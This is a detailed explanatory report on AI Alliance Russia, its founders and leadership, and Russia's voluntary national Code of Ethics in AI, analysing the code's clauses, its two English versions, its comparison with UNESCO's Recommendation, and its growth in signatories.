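# The AI Alliance Russia and Russia's National Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence

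## What the AI Alliance is and how it came to write a national code

The AI Alliance Russia (Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта) is an association of large Russian companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Six organisations founded it in November 2019: Sberbank, the country's largest bank; the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK); the mobile operator MTS; the oil producer Gazprom Neft; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state investment fund. Two years later the Alliance produced Russia's national Code of Ethics in the field of AI, a voluntary document that organisations have been signing since 26 October 2021. The Alliance also runs the commission that admits signatories.

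Two other bodies have similar names. IBM and Meta launched an international AI Alliance in 2023, and its American trade body, the AI Alliance Association, lobbies for open-source AI. Both are separate from the Russian Alliance. The AI Alliance Network does include the Russian Alliance. Its 18 national associations, from 15 countries including China, India, Brazil and Iran, launched it in December 2024 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual AI conference. Vladimir Putin watched the signing, according to TASS's *Russia's Alliance for Artificial Intelligence joins international AI-alliance*. The network's secretary general is a Sberbank manager.

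The Russian Alliance is an industry association funded by its members and backed by the state. Kirill Bulatov, then its head, told the state news agency TASS in November 2020 that it took no state money and relied on contributions from its member companies, in an interview available on the Alliance's website. The state supports it in other ways. A ministry oversees it, half its founders are state-owned, and officials regularly include it when they write AI policy.

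### The founding

Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, announced the plan at AI Journey on 8 November 2019. He described a public-private partnership open to companies of any size, with Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as the government partner and the Ministry of Economic Development in charge of the topic. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* uses the stronger word "supervised" for the ministry's role. The six signed their agreement at the same conference.

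The agreement they signed was fairly loose. The business news site EWDN, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported that the alliance would not be a legal entity and that its members did not intend to ask for state funding. They would pool their own resources and look for private investors. MTS might contribute anonymised data from its 78 million customers, and RDIF said it had already attracted $2 billion to Russian AI companies. The declared goal was a leading position on world markets, and TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* adds narrower ones, such as joint work on the rules for driverless transport. With no state money involved, the "partnership" seems to have meant mainly access to officials.

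The Alliance's founding was timed to follow a new state strategy. On 10 October 2019, four weeks before Gref's announcement, Putin signed Decree No. 490, which approved a National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence up to 2030. The strategy has six objectives. Five concern supply: research, software, data, hardware, and trained people together with a better-informed public. The sixth is a system for regulating the social relations that arise from AI, and an ethics code would later fit under this objective. The Russian Ministry of Economic Development's notice *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the strategy and mentions the Alliance as something that "business has formed". It also reports a new government subcommittee on AI, dating from 23 November 2019, within three weeks of the Alliance's founding. Its co-chairs were Gref, who headed the Alliance's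 leading member, and the minister for economic development, whose department was to supervise the whole enterprise.

By the end of 2020 the loose agreement had become a registered association. Its council held its first meeting after registration around 1 December, the date of AI Alliance Russia's press release *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020). The founders were still the only members.

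### Owners, members and leaders

The state controls three of the founders. Sberbank is a state-owned bank, and Gref is a former economy minister. RDIF is Russia's sovereign wealth fund. Gazprom Neft is the oil subsidiary of Gazprom, the majority state-owned gas company.

The other three founders were private in 2019. The holding company Sistema controls MTS. Yandex had a Dutch parent company, American directors and a difficult relationship with the Kremlin. In the month the Alliance was founded, Yandex accepted a "public interest foundation" with two seats on its board and the power to block any sale of more than ten per cent of its shares. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, treat that foundation as the Kremlin's representative inside the company. In 2024 the Dutch parent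 sold the Russian business to Russian investors. Mail.ru Group renamed itself VK in October 2021, and two months later companies close to Gazprom took control of it. The three private founders have thus moved closer to the state since 2019, though not all in the same way.

Later members came mostly from heavy industry, farming and construction. A February 2024 list from Skoltech (2024), a Moscow technology university, includes the steelmaker Severstal, the petrochemicals company Sibur, the agricultural group Rusagro, the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser producer Uralchem and unnamed "other organizations". There is no comparable list for 2026. The Alliance's website shows members' logos followed by "and others". News items on the site from July 2026 list T-Technologies, the parent of T-Bank, as a member, and still list Yandex as one.

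Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, chairs the supervisory board. Valeria Vorobyova has been chief executive since March 2025. She came directly from government, where from 2022 she headed the Department of Strategic Development and Innovation at the Ministry of Economic Development and oversaw work on the national AI strategy. The same department issued the 2019 notice about the Alliance.

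### What it does besides ethics

The Alliance works mostly to get Russian organisations to use AI and to train people who can build it. Ethics is a small part of its work. Nearly all the information about the Alliance's work comes from the Alliance or its members.

Alliance companies and the publisher Prosveshchenie wrote a set of textbooks, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, for grades 5 to 9. The education ministry put them on the federal list of approved textbooks, for use from September 2026. There is also a rating of how well universities train AI specialists. The third edition, in August 2025, covered 203 universities in 68 regions and gave HSE University in Moscow the top grade, A++, for the first time. The criteria include employers' demand for graduates, so the companies that hire the students influence their universities' ratings.

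The Alliance runs six industry clubs for businesses, in finance, agriculture, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and construction, where companies try to agree on common standards. The telecommunications club, chaired by the operator Rostelecom, first met on 22 April 2026. In July 2026 the Alliance launched a free online catalogue of AI projects. It lists dozens of finished projects and more than 5,000 possible uses, according to CNews' *Альянс в сфере ИИ запустил «Витрину кейсов»* (2026). The possible uses are ideas, so their number is not evidence of adoption.

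Members also promote Russian models abroad. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, they shared a stand under the name "Russian AI Center", with Sberbank's language model GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as the main exhibit. Vedyakhin gave several interviews to Chinese media there, sometimes as chairman of the Alliance and sometimes as a Sberbank executive, and it is often unclear whether he was promoting the Alliance or the bank.

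The Alliance and the digital ministry also jointly wrote a draft concept for regulating AI up to 2030, which the ministry presented in August 2025 (www1.ru, 2025). The draft sets out principles, including human-centredness, technological sovereignty and a ban on causing harm, but no specific bills. A year later there was a bill, and Vedyakhin said that the Alliance had "played an important role" in drafting it by presenting a single business position. In the same interview, summarised in AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026), he added that heads of member companies sit on the president's AI task force and lead key working groups. This is the Alliance's own estimate of its influence, and lobbyists tend to overstate theirs, but the joint authorship of the 2025 concept makes it more credible.

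### Who leads whom?

Petrella and her co-authors offer the best-known explanation for this. They argue that in the United States and China, private technology companies drive AI and the government works with them. In Russia, the state handed the effort to companies it owns, above all Sberbank, rather than leading it directly or leaving it to private firms.

The evidence from Petrella and colleagues is mostly about who drafted government AI policy. Sberbank drafted the 2019 AI "roadmap", the national strategy and the federal AI project meant to carry out the strategy. It had good reason to volunteer. In February 2020, when the roadmap's budget stood at 244 billion roubles, Sberbank offered to cover 112 billion, but about 55 billion of the total was for AI in its own business, which it would probably have bought anyway. Sberbank appealed to the Kremlin because it was loyal and had a record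 of modernising itself. Yandex, by most accounts the stronger technology firm, contributed to the strategy but did not apply to write a roadmap. Petrella and colleagues saw "little visible cooperation" in the Alliance's first year. They credit it with one success, lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", zones where companies can test new technology under relaxed rules.

The Alliance's ownership only partly supports these claims. Three of its founders were state-controlled and three were private, and the industrial companies that joined later were mainly private. Yandex also became closely involved. By 2024 its director for AI development, Alexander Krainov, sat on the supervisory board and chaired the Alliance's Science Council. The finding that the Alliance had achieved little was fair in 2020, when it had produced only a library of about 40 projects and trial lessons in schools, but it is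 now out of date.

The Alliance's leadership fits the thesis much better than the shareholdings do. Sberbank's chief executive announced the Alliance at Sberbank's conference, a Sberbank executive chairs it, and a former official of the supervising ministry manages it. A private company can have real influence in such a body, but it seems unlikely that one could lead it against the wishes of Sberbank and the ministry.

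### From a presidential request to a signed code

The code is soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without being legally binding. When soft law works, it does so through reputation and peer pressure, and by giving legislators wording to borrow later. The Alliance calls the code nonbinding and voluntary, and limits it to civilian uses of AI.

The opening lines of AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) further limit its scope to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet cover. Each new statute on AI therefore narrows that scope.

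According to *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a paper from the AI Centre of the diplomatic university MGIMO, lists of principles had multiplied without preventing harm, while states were not ready for strict laws that might hold the technology back, and codes were the option in between. The centre's director sits on the code's commission, so this is an insider's view. Russia also had a more particular reason to choose a non-binding code. It was loosening its rules through the sandboxes that the Alliance had lobbied for, and a binding code would have worked against that.

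The idea of a code came from Putin, and earlier than most accounts say. On 9 November 2019, at the conference where the Alliance was founded, he suggested that "the professional community and companies" think about drawing up moral rules for dealings between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. Little seems to have followed. He raised the subject again at AI Journey on 4 December 2020, and this time it was taken up. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), an American newsletter, reports that the speech dealt mainly with data, schools and the digital transformation of the economy, and that the call for a moral and ethical code was one item among many. Putin also conceded that the country did "not have enough experience in enforcement" with the newest technologies. That month the government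 approved the final federal AI project, which still included a public discussion of AI ethics after its budget was cut from a proposed 120 billion roubles to 36.3 billion.

Drafting took up most of 2021, and accounts of who did it differ in emphasis. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* credits the Alliance, the Analytical Center under the Russian government and the Ministry of Economic Development. The Alliance says it developed the code itself, "with the support of" those two bodies and the Presidential Administration. HSE University, whose experts took part, says the work was done at the Alliance's headquarters. Vedyakhin said that Sberbank had contributed considerably. These accounts are compatible, and in all of them the companies that the code addresses helped to write it, with the government involved.

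Consultation followed at Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation; the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament; and the Civic Chamber, a state-created advisory body that is supposed to speak for the public. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved. The MGIMO paper describes a year-long search for compromise between "the state, the academic community, and business". Consumers, patients and employees, about whom AI systems make decisions, appear in this account only through the Civic Chamber.

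The Alliance's six founding members signed the code on 26 October 2021 at TASS in Moscow, along with universities and state companies such as Rosatom, during a forum titled "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". The official presence was heavy for a voluntary industry document. It included Chernyshenko, Sergey Kiriyenko, who was first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, and Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the president's directorate for information technology. TASS reported that the nonbinding code would become part of the federal AI project and of the national strategy for the information society.

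The speakers were open about what they hoped to gain from the code. Vedyakhin expected it to increase trust in AI in Russian society and, as a result, expand the industry. Matveeva thought it would help Russian developers sell their products abroad. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar at HSE University who had worked on the text, predicted that its provisions would become part of technical standards and law "one way or another".

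## What the code asks for

The code is about ten pages long. The first part sets out six principles in 23 clauses, and the second covers definitions, joining and implementation. The code has three versions: the Russian original; the English translation that AI Alliance Russia published in October 2021 (the 2021 text); and a later English version, *AI Ethics Code*, which the Alliance posted in 2023 after removing most references to Russia (the international text). The clause numbers are the same in all three.

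### Scope and "AI actors"

The code covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for civil purposes, which, read literally, leaves out any system that the armed forces also use. For civil systems it covers every stage from design to use, but only where Russian law leaves a gap. Two clauses fit badly with this second limit because they require things signatories already had to do. Clause 1.3 requires everyone to know and obey Russian law, and clause 2.6 begins by requiring them to obey the rules on personal data.

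The code addresses "AI actors", which it defines broadly. They include developers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, experts who test systems, people who write regulations and standards, and anyone else whose actions could affect what a system does. Customers who receive a product or service also count, so a pensioner who asks a bank's chatbot about a deposit is an AI actor. Foreigners are included if the system runs in Russia or concerns people there.

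The broad list of actors makes it harder for a company to blame somebody outside the code, such as a data supplier. It also gives duties to people who can do little to fulfil them, such as ordinary customers, who cannot check a training set for discrimination. Clause 2.2 deals with this by scaling responsibility to each actor's role and real influence. A more serious gap is that the list omits people whom a system judges but does not serve, such as job applicants whose CVs a program rejects. The code is meant to protect them but gives them no right of appeal.

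### Duties and recommendations

The English versions use "must", "should" and "are encouraged to". The difference between "must" and "should" comes mostly from the translators, because both translate the same Russian word, *dolzhny*. The important distinction is between *dolzhny* and *rekomenduetsya* ("it is recommended"). The table sorts the main clauses by the Russian wording.

| Principle | Firm duties | Recommendations and options |
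|---|---|---|
| 1. Human interests and rights come first | Treat people and their rights as the highest value; preserve human autonomy; obey the law; check that systems do not intentionally discriminate | Build tools that detect discrimination; assess and monitor risks |
| 2. Responsibility in creating and using AI | Match precautions to risk; prevent foreseeable and morally unacceptable consequences; do no deliberate harm; protect data and systems | Tell users when they are dealing with AI; cooperate on the threats from "strong" AI; certify systems voluntarily |
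| 3. Humans answer for the consequences | Supervise AI systems; leave moral choice and responsibility with people | Work out who is responsible at each stage |
| 4. AI should serve its purpose and benefit people | Use systems only for their stated purpose; encourage the development of safe and ethical AI | None |
| 5. Developing AI comes before competition | None | Compare systems fairly; keep up professional skills; share data and warnings about vulnerabilities |
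| 6. Maximum transparency about AI | None | Give users reliable information about limits and harms; raise public awareness |

Even the duties in the left-hand column are weak, because organisations that join agree only to follow the code's "recommendations", a word that here covers everything in it. Still, the verbs show what the drafters were willing to state firmly. The code makes it a duty to encourage the development of AI but only recommends telling people that they are talking to a machine, and its principle of "maximum transparency" contains no duties.

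Clause 1.5, on risk assessment, is worded especially cautiously. It endorses assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, but only for critical applications, in special cases, and if the assessment does not harm the system's performance, its security or the developer's trade secrets. A developer who did not want an outside assessor could almost always find an unmet condition.

Other clauses are more demanding. Clause 1.2 requires developers to try to foresee, while creating a system, whether it could damage people's cognitive abilities, and forbids them to build systems that do so deliberately. Clause 2.4 prohibits systems capable of deliberately harming people, property or the environment, from design and testing onwards. Both prohibitions cover only deliberate harm, but most of the harm that AI does is accidental.

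### Bias that nobody intended

Clause 1.4, on discrimination, has the same limit. Actors must take measures to verify that their algorithms, data and methods do not lead to *intentional* discrimination against individuals or groups. The code only encourages them to develop and use methods that detect and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status or private life.

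The Alliance's introductory slides, also titled *AI Ethics Code*, cite an Amazon hiring tool as an example of an ethical problem that AI has already caused, with a link to a Reuters report. The tool was trained on the company's past hiring and discriminated against women. According to the slides, about 60 per cent of the candidates it chose were men, but that figure is hard to interpret without the share of men among the applicants. Nobody programmed the tool to favour men, so its makers would have met the firm duty in clause 1.4, and only the recommendation would have applied to them.

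*AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* (Ignatyev, 2022), a paper from MGIMO's AI Centre, distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness. Individual fairness means treating everyone equally, without discriminating on special grounds. Group fairness means that outcomes do not differ systematically between groups, such as men and women. The firm part of clause 1.4 tests the developer's state of mind rather than either kind of fairness.

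Clause 2.3, however, requires actors to prevent or limit "morally unacceptable" consequences that they can reasonably foresee. By now any developer can foresee that a tool trained on an unequal hiring record may repeat the inequality. On this reading the hiring tool would breach a firm duty, but a signatory would have to combine two clauses to see this, and the one about discrimination implies the opposite.

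Clause 1.4 also has an exemption under which rules that treat groups of users differently do not count as discrimination if the actor has openly declared them. Some such exemption is sensible, because a service may want to offer pensioners a discount or keep children away from adult content. But this one has no test of purpose or fairness, and it covers every characteristic on the list, including race and religion. An employer probably could not rely on it to announce separate rules for men and women, since applicants are not clearly "users" of a hiring tool and Russian labour law separately forbids sex discrimination, but then applicants would be protected by the law rather than by the code.

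Later guidance is better on this point. *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (Neznamov, 2024) recommends auditing models for bias whether or not anyone intended it. Its editor, Andrey Neznamov, is a Sberbank manager who chairs the code's Commission. The White Paper is weaker on the causes of bias. It attributes bias "solely" to training data, then cites a UNESCO report that also lists the choice of algorithm and the conditions of use as causes.

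One of the White Paper's own examples also contradicts its diagnosis. An audit of nearly 50,000 medical records found that an American algorithm for predicting how much care patients would need gave black patients lower risk scores. The developers had used past spending on care as a measure of need, and poorer patients had spent less. The result would be unfair even if the spending records were accurate. A developer who took the diagnosis literally might collect more of the same data without making the algorithm any fairer.

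### An assistant that students took for a person

The slides also mention an AI system that taught at a university for six months without any student realising it was an AI. This was Jill Watson, a teaching assistant at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, based on IBM's Watson. It reminded students of deadlines and asked questions to start discussions. Neznamov gives the period as about five months and adds that some students were going to call Jill Watson an "outstanding teacher".

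Clause 2.5 encourages actors to tell users that they are dealing with AI when this affects human rights and critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction if they wish. Jill Watson probably does not meet that condition. Education is arguably a critical area of life, but a deadline reminder is a minor part of it. The case for telling students would have been much stronger if the assistant had graded their work. The university could therefore have followed the clause without telling them. The right to end the interaction would not have helped the students much either, since people who think they are talking to a human have no reason to use it.

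The Commission also reads the clause narrowly. In the FAQ on its website, *AI Ethics Code*, it says that disclosure is desirable and builds trust but should not be a universal requirement, because in many situations it may be unjustified or the use of AI may be obvious. That seems right for a navigation app. The White Paper takes the same position and adds two useful limits. A system should not claim to be a real person, and a user who asks should get an honest reply. Under this guidance, Jill Watson could have waited until a student asked before disclosing that it was an AI.

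Some of the White Paper's other advice is harder to defend. It suggests that drawing attention to AI may be undesirable in urgent services such as booking medical appointments, because patients might distrust the system and lose the benefit. A page later it notes that some patients will share sensitive health information only with a human, and these patients would be misled if they weren't told about the AI. The European Union's AI Act, which the White Paper also describes, legally requires that people be told when they are using a chatbot.

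### "Where reasonably applicable"

Clause 3.1 calls for "comprehensive" human supervision of any AI system, with the extent depending on the system's purpose. Actors might, for example, record important human decisions or log what the system does. They should also let a person cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". The Russian verb here is *sleduet*, which is milder than *dolzhny* and appears in no other clause of the first part.

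Ludmila Bogatyreva, who headed the digital solutions department at the agency Polylog, questioned this phrase in August 2022, asking what the criteria for reasonable applicability were, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. She said general guidance was important, but the market needed clearer and more specific rules, and a sound regulatory foundation mattered more.

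The best defence of the code's generality is that it has to cover both a music recommender and a system that reads X-rays. Ignatyev argues that codes by their nature cannot give developers full practical guidance at the design stage, and that more specific rules should follow, fitted to the type of system, its conditions of use and the people it may affect. Neznamov similarly writes that people need to be able to challenge decisions with legal consequences, but that extending this to every decision would be extreme.

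This reply works for the duty to supervise, which already varies with a system's purpose. It works less well for "where reasonably applicable", the phrase that Bogatyreva criticised. The power to cancel applies only to socially and legally significant decisions, which already excludes traffic forecasts and playlists. The phrase therefore loosens human control over the decisions that matter most. This may be justified in some cases, such as when a bank's system has to block a suspicious payment at once, but even then a person could reverse the decision afterwards.

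The Commission has since added some detail. In March 2024 it issued guidance on the transparency of algorithms (*Recommendations of the Commission on the Implementation of the Code of Ethics*, 2024). The White Paper advises that a judge or another responsible specialist should review and approve anything an AI system proposes in court, and that the people in the case should be able to challenge results that affect them. Bogatyreva's objection is therefore weaker now than in 2022, at least for courts, though the guidance, like the code, is voluntary.

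### Self-improving AI and "strong" AI

Clause 2.9 has an unusual heading for an industry code: "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves its own design, and the improved version then does the same. The two sentences under the heading are about universal or "strong" AI and do not mention self-improvement. The first encourages actors to cooperate in finding out how someone might create such AI and in preventing the threats it could bring. The second places its use under state control.

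Strong AI differs from self-improving AI because "strong" describes the range of a system's abilities, while self-improvement is a way of acquiring them. A system that only writes and tests software could help build its own successor without being strong in the code's sense, and a very general system might never change itself. The drafters perhaps assumed that one leads to the other. Clause 2.9 gives no instruction to a developer whose system has begun to improve itself unless the system is also universal.

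State control also applies late in the process, because it covers the *use* of strong AI, while self-improvement would happen during development. It is unclear how much control the clause means. The 2021 text puts the use of strong AI itself under state control, but the Russian refers to the "question" of using it, which could mean anything from a licence for each system to a general say over policy. The international text follows the Russian with "issues concerning the use", but changes "strong" to "general".

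### Two English texts

Some differences between the international text and the 2021 text come from translation, and others are changes of substance. The table shows the changes of substance. In every row, the Russian original agrees with the 2021 text.

| Subject | 2021 text | International text |
|---|---|---|
| Law that actors must obey (1.3, 2.6) | Russian legislation | "National legislation" |
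| Major decisions about AI (2.1) and support for its development (4.2) | Take "national priorities" into account | No mention of national priorities |
| Cooperation between developers (5.3) | A "national school" of AI, with national software libraries and tools | An "international school", with open international frameworks |
| Investment and research (5.3) | Russian investors and research centres | Investors and research centres, with no country given |
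| Legal basis | The Russian constitution, the national AI and security strategies, and ratified treaties on rights | The actors' own national legislation, and international treaties |
| Who is an AI actor | Those whose systems operate in Russia or concern people there | Anyone involved in the life of an AI system |
| Who runs the Commission's secretariat | The Alliance | Left blank |

One copy of the *AI Ethics Code* has a row of underscores where the Alliance's name should be, apparently so that other countries can fill in a body of their own. The blank is easy to miss in the designed version.

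These changes let a foreign company sign without promising to obey Russian law or serve Russian priorities. They also make the code's content vary by signatory, because "national legislation" means different laws for a company in Minsk and one in Nairobi. The text does not specify which country's law applies to a company that works in several. The code also covers less in countries with more AI law, because it applies only to what the law leaves open.

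The other changes make the English more accurate. In the 2021 text, actors "should" monitor risks over the long term (1.5) and use reliable information when they compare systems (5.1). The Russian text only recommends both, which the international text correctly translates as "encouraged". The international text is therefore a better guide to how strict the code is, although the 2021 text shows more clearly whose code it is.

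Foreign readers can easily confuse the Russian national code with the international text. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a notice from a legal information service, describes the national code in the international text's wording, including its reference to "national legislation". The notice does not mention that the national code ties ethics to Russia's national priorities and security strategy.

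### The code beside UNESCO's Recommendation

Much of the code resembles AI ethics documents from elsewhere. Leushina and Karpov (2022), in *Этика искусственного интеллекта в стандартах и рекомендациях*, a Russian review of AI ethics standards, note how similar and abstract the documents of international and regional organisations are. UNESCO's 193 member states, including Russia, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021, within a month of the code's first signing. Both documents deal with human rights, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and human control, and both cover the whole life cycle of an AI system.

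UNESCO's Recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, whereas the code forbids no specific use except deliberate harm. The White Paper reports that UNESCO also wants users to be able to appeal and seek compensation when AI violates their rights. The code offers only the possibility of cancelling a decision, where reasonably applicable.

The code gives more weight to tradition than UNESCO does. Both value cultural diversity, but clause 1.1 of the code adds the preservation of the "traditions and foundations" of nations, peoples, and ethnic and social groups. A group's traditions can conflict with the rights of its members, for instance over what work women may do. The clause does not say outright which should prevail, but it suggests that rights should, because it treats the individual's rights as the highest value and traditions as one of several things to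 take into account.

The fifth principle, which ranks the development of AI above competition, has no counterpart in UNESCO's text. UNESCO asks governments to keep markets competitive and to prevent the abuse of dominant positions. China's AI ethics code, published a month before Russia's, also forbids monopolies, according to *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The clauses under the Russian heading are milder than the heading. They encourage rivals to warn each other about security flaws, share data and compare their products honestly, and clause 5.1 gives fair competition as its aim. Small developers could gain a lot from shared data. But the companies that drafted the code include some of the largest in the Russian market, and the code contains no warning about the risks of such large companies cooperating too closely.

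## Who has signed and what signing involves

The code addresses almost everyone who deals with AI, but its public register is meant only for commercial, scientific and public organisations. An organisation becomes a signatory by applying to join, getting approval from the code's Commission and entering the register.

### How an organisation joins

The applicant sends a signed form to the Alliance by post, by email, through the website or through a state system such as GosKlyuch, a government app for electronic signatures. The Commission's rules, *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики* (2022), describe joining as a declaration, but an applicant becomes a signatory only when the Commission approves the application. The Commission can refer a doubtful case to the signatories' ethics officers or to the Supervisory Council, a higher body of officials, companies, experts and religious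 representatives. The rules contain no criteria for refusing an applicant.

Each signatory is supposed to name an AI ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the code and is the contact person. The code recommends naming the officer on joining or within two months. Under the Commission's rules, officers introduce the code in their own organisations, pass on the Commission's decisions and answer its questions where confidentiality allows. They can also meet at least once a year to elect the Commission and its chair. A signatory may also set up an internal ethics committee for disputed cases, and model rules for such committees have existed since October 2023.

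The international text, *AI Ethics Code*, imposes no audits, reporting duties or penalties on those who join. As an incentive, membership "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support, but the text is vague about who would take it into account and what kind of support is covered.

The Commission's rules go further than the code. The Commission can ask signatories for information, and if an ethics officer repeatedly fails to supply it without good reason, the Alliance may ask the organisation to appoint someone else. Breaking the code is also a ground for removal from the register, and the Commission can propose an expulsion to the Supervisory Council. But the rules leave out most of the procedure for expulsion, such as who investigates, what counts as proof and whether the accused organisation may reply.

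The Commission also does not consider how ministries, parliament, courts, inspectorates or the Bank of Russia apply the code. It could question a signatory company that supplies software to a court, but not the court itself.

### From 30 signatories to 1,294

Apart from the Alliance's founders, the first signatories included the telecoms operator Rostelecom, Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021). An early copy of the register also lists the cybersecurity group InfoWatch, the property website Cian and the Skolkovo Foundation near the top.

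Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko forecast more than 100 signatories by the end of 2021, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). The Alliance had about 30 signatories in November, and its website lists no further signing until 2022, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. The later totals in the table also come from the Alliance or its members.

| Date | Signatories |
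|---|---|
| November 2021 | About 30 |
| September 2023 | More than 200 |
| November 2023 | More than 330 |
| Mid-2024 | More than 400 |
| 18 September 2024 | 820 |
| June 2025 | More than 900 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 |

Most signings are small ceremonies at conferences. AI Alliance Russia's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at RIF 2024* (2024) reports that eight organisations, including the online retailer Ozon, joined at the Russian Internet Forum in May 2024. Eleven had joined at AI Journey the previous November, according to the alliance's *AI Journey* (2023). At that rate, the code would have taken many more years to reach 800 signatories.

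On 18 September 2024, 423 organisations joined the code at the International Technology Congress, bringing the total to 820. AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that two associations signed and brought in their members as "associate signatories", a new status. The associations were RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence (ALRII). An associate declares its support for the code but has no part in the institution of ethics officers or in the work of the Commission. Ten Russian organisations signed separately.

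It is unclear whether each member company decided to join or the associations decided for them. RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, spoke at the signing mainly about business abroad. He argued that Russian companies could not lead in AI by selling only at home, and needed partnerships and common standards with the BRICS countries. Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration hoped that all participants would follow the code's basic principles "regardless of their status".

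The 423 made up 52 per cent of all signatories that evening and 33 per cent in April 2026. Adding two later group signings, of 33 foreign organisations in June 2025 and 73 organisations on 17 September, apparently also in 2025, brings the share to about 41 per cent. The true share of signatories who joined in groups is probably higher. The total grew by almost 400 between June 2025 and April 2026, but the 73 are the only newcomers from that period in the Alliance's list of events. Three associations joined at the September event, so the other newcomers may be their members.

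The public register has 537 numbered entries, with 84 in the foreign list from June 2025 and 453 in the Russian list from October 2025. That is well under half of the total that the website showed six months later. RUSSOFT and ALRII take up one line each, so a customer cannot use the register to check whether a particular software company is an associate. The register also omits the ethics officers, although the Commission's rules require the Alliance to publish their details within one working day of an approval.

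The figure of 1,294 comes from the code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, in April 2026, and there seems to be no later one. Chernyshenko quoted the code in a September 2026 lecture, but the state broadcaster RT reported no new total. Outside reports do not provide an independent check. DataGuidance, for example, took the 2024 figures from an announcement by the government's National Center for AI.

### Russian signatories

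Roughly three-quarters of the 453 Russian entries are companies, some of them state-owned. About 50 are universities. The rest are mainly research institutes, hospitals, state agencies and non-profit organisations, plus about 15 associations. These approximate figures come from classifying the entries by name, and a few names appear twice.

The list covers the top of the Russian market well. Besides the Alliance's founders, it includes the banks VTB, Gazprombank and T-Bank, the facial-recognition companies VisionLabs and NtechLab, and large state companies such as Gazprom, Rosatom and Russian Railways. Two of the rest are sole traders, and many are small software firms, for which signing is an easy way to appear beside Sberbank and Yandex.

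The October 2025 list of signatories includes the government's Analytical Center, technical agencies, regional IT centres and the Russian State Library, but no federal ministry. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a summary by the organisers of a conference where foreign organisations signed the code, is therefore generous in counting "federal and regional government bodies" among the signatories. The list also includes a planetarium and a puppet theatre in Volgograd, whose signatures reveal little about how Russia develops AI.

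### Foreign signatories

The Alliance reported 27 foreign signatories from 20 countries in November 2023. Eleven months later, *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (AI Alliance Russia, 2024) announced eight new foreign participants but repeated the old figure in the standard paragraph that ends the Alliance's press releases, so that paragraph was out of date. The register had 51 foreign entries in April 2025. *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (AI Alliance Russia, 2025) reported that another 33 organisations from 22 countries joined in June, bringing the total to 84. Four names on the June list appear twice, so the real number is about 80.

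African organisations are the largest group. Idoma Voice's *Global boost for AI ethics code with 15 new companies* reported that 15 foreign companies, mostly African, joined in 2023, from countries including Nigeria, Zambia, Senegal and Uganda. Others from Burundi, Ethiopia, Niger and Tanzania signed in June 2025. Belarus has 11 entries, mostly universities and state research institutes, but also including Sberbank's Belarusian bank. The rest are in Central Asia, the Middle East, South and South-East Asia and Latin America, with a few in Europe.

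The list does not give the organisations' sizes but, judging by their names, most are small technology firms, consultancies, charities and associations, including an events company and an association of electric-car drivers. A few are more influential, including the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a state body; KORIKA, an Indonesian association that works on national AI policy; and a communications ministry, apparently Syria's.

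No leading foreign AI developer is on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are absent, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. China has no entry, even though its AI associations work with the Russian Alliance through the AI Alliance Network. Organisations from many countries have joined, which supports the "global demand" that Neznamov saw in the June 2025 signing, but that demand does not extend to the companies whose models most of the world uses.

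Some foreign signatories also sit on the International Expert Council on AI Ethics, which has 40 members from 23 countries. Saudi consultant Fadwa AlBawardi and Russian researcher Sergey Kladko jointly head the council. It is preparing an international document on how different cultures apply common ethical principles. This gives foreign signatories some influence over later texts, though the code was finished before any of them joined.

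### The Commission and what it publishes

In April 2026 the Commission had 23 members, including Neznamov, its chair, Krainov of Yandex, managers from MTS and the mobile operator VimpelCom, a deputy head of the Alliance and academics from several universities. The rules call for a balance between business and a combined group of science and public organisations. Only representatives of signatories can vote, though outsiders may attend as observers. The organisations that the Commission might have to expel therefore also choose its members. No member is listed as holding a post in a consumer, patient or employee organisation.

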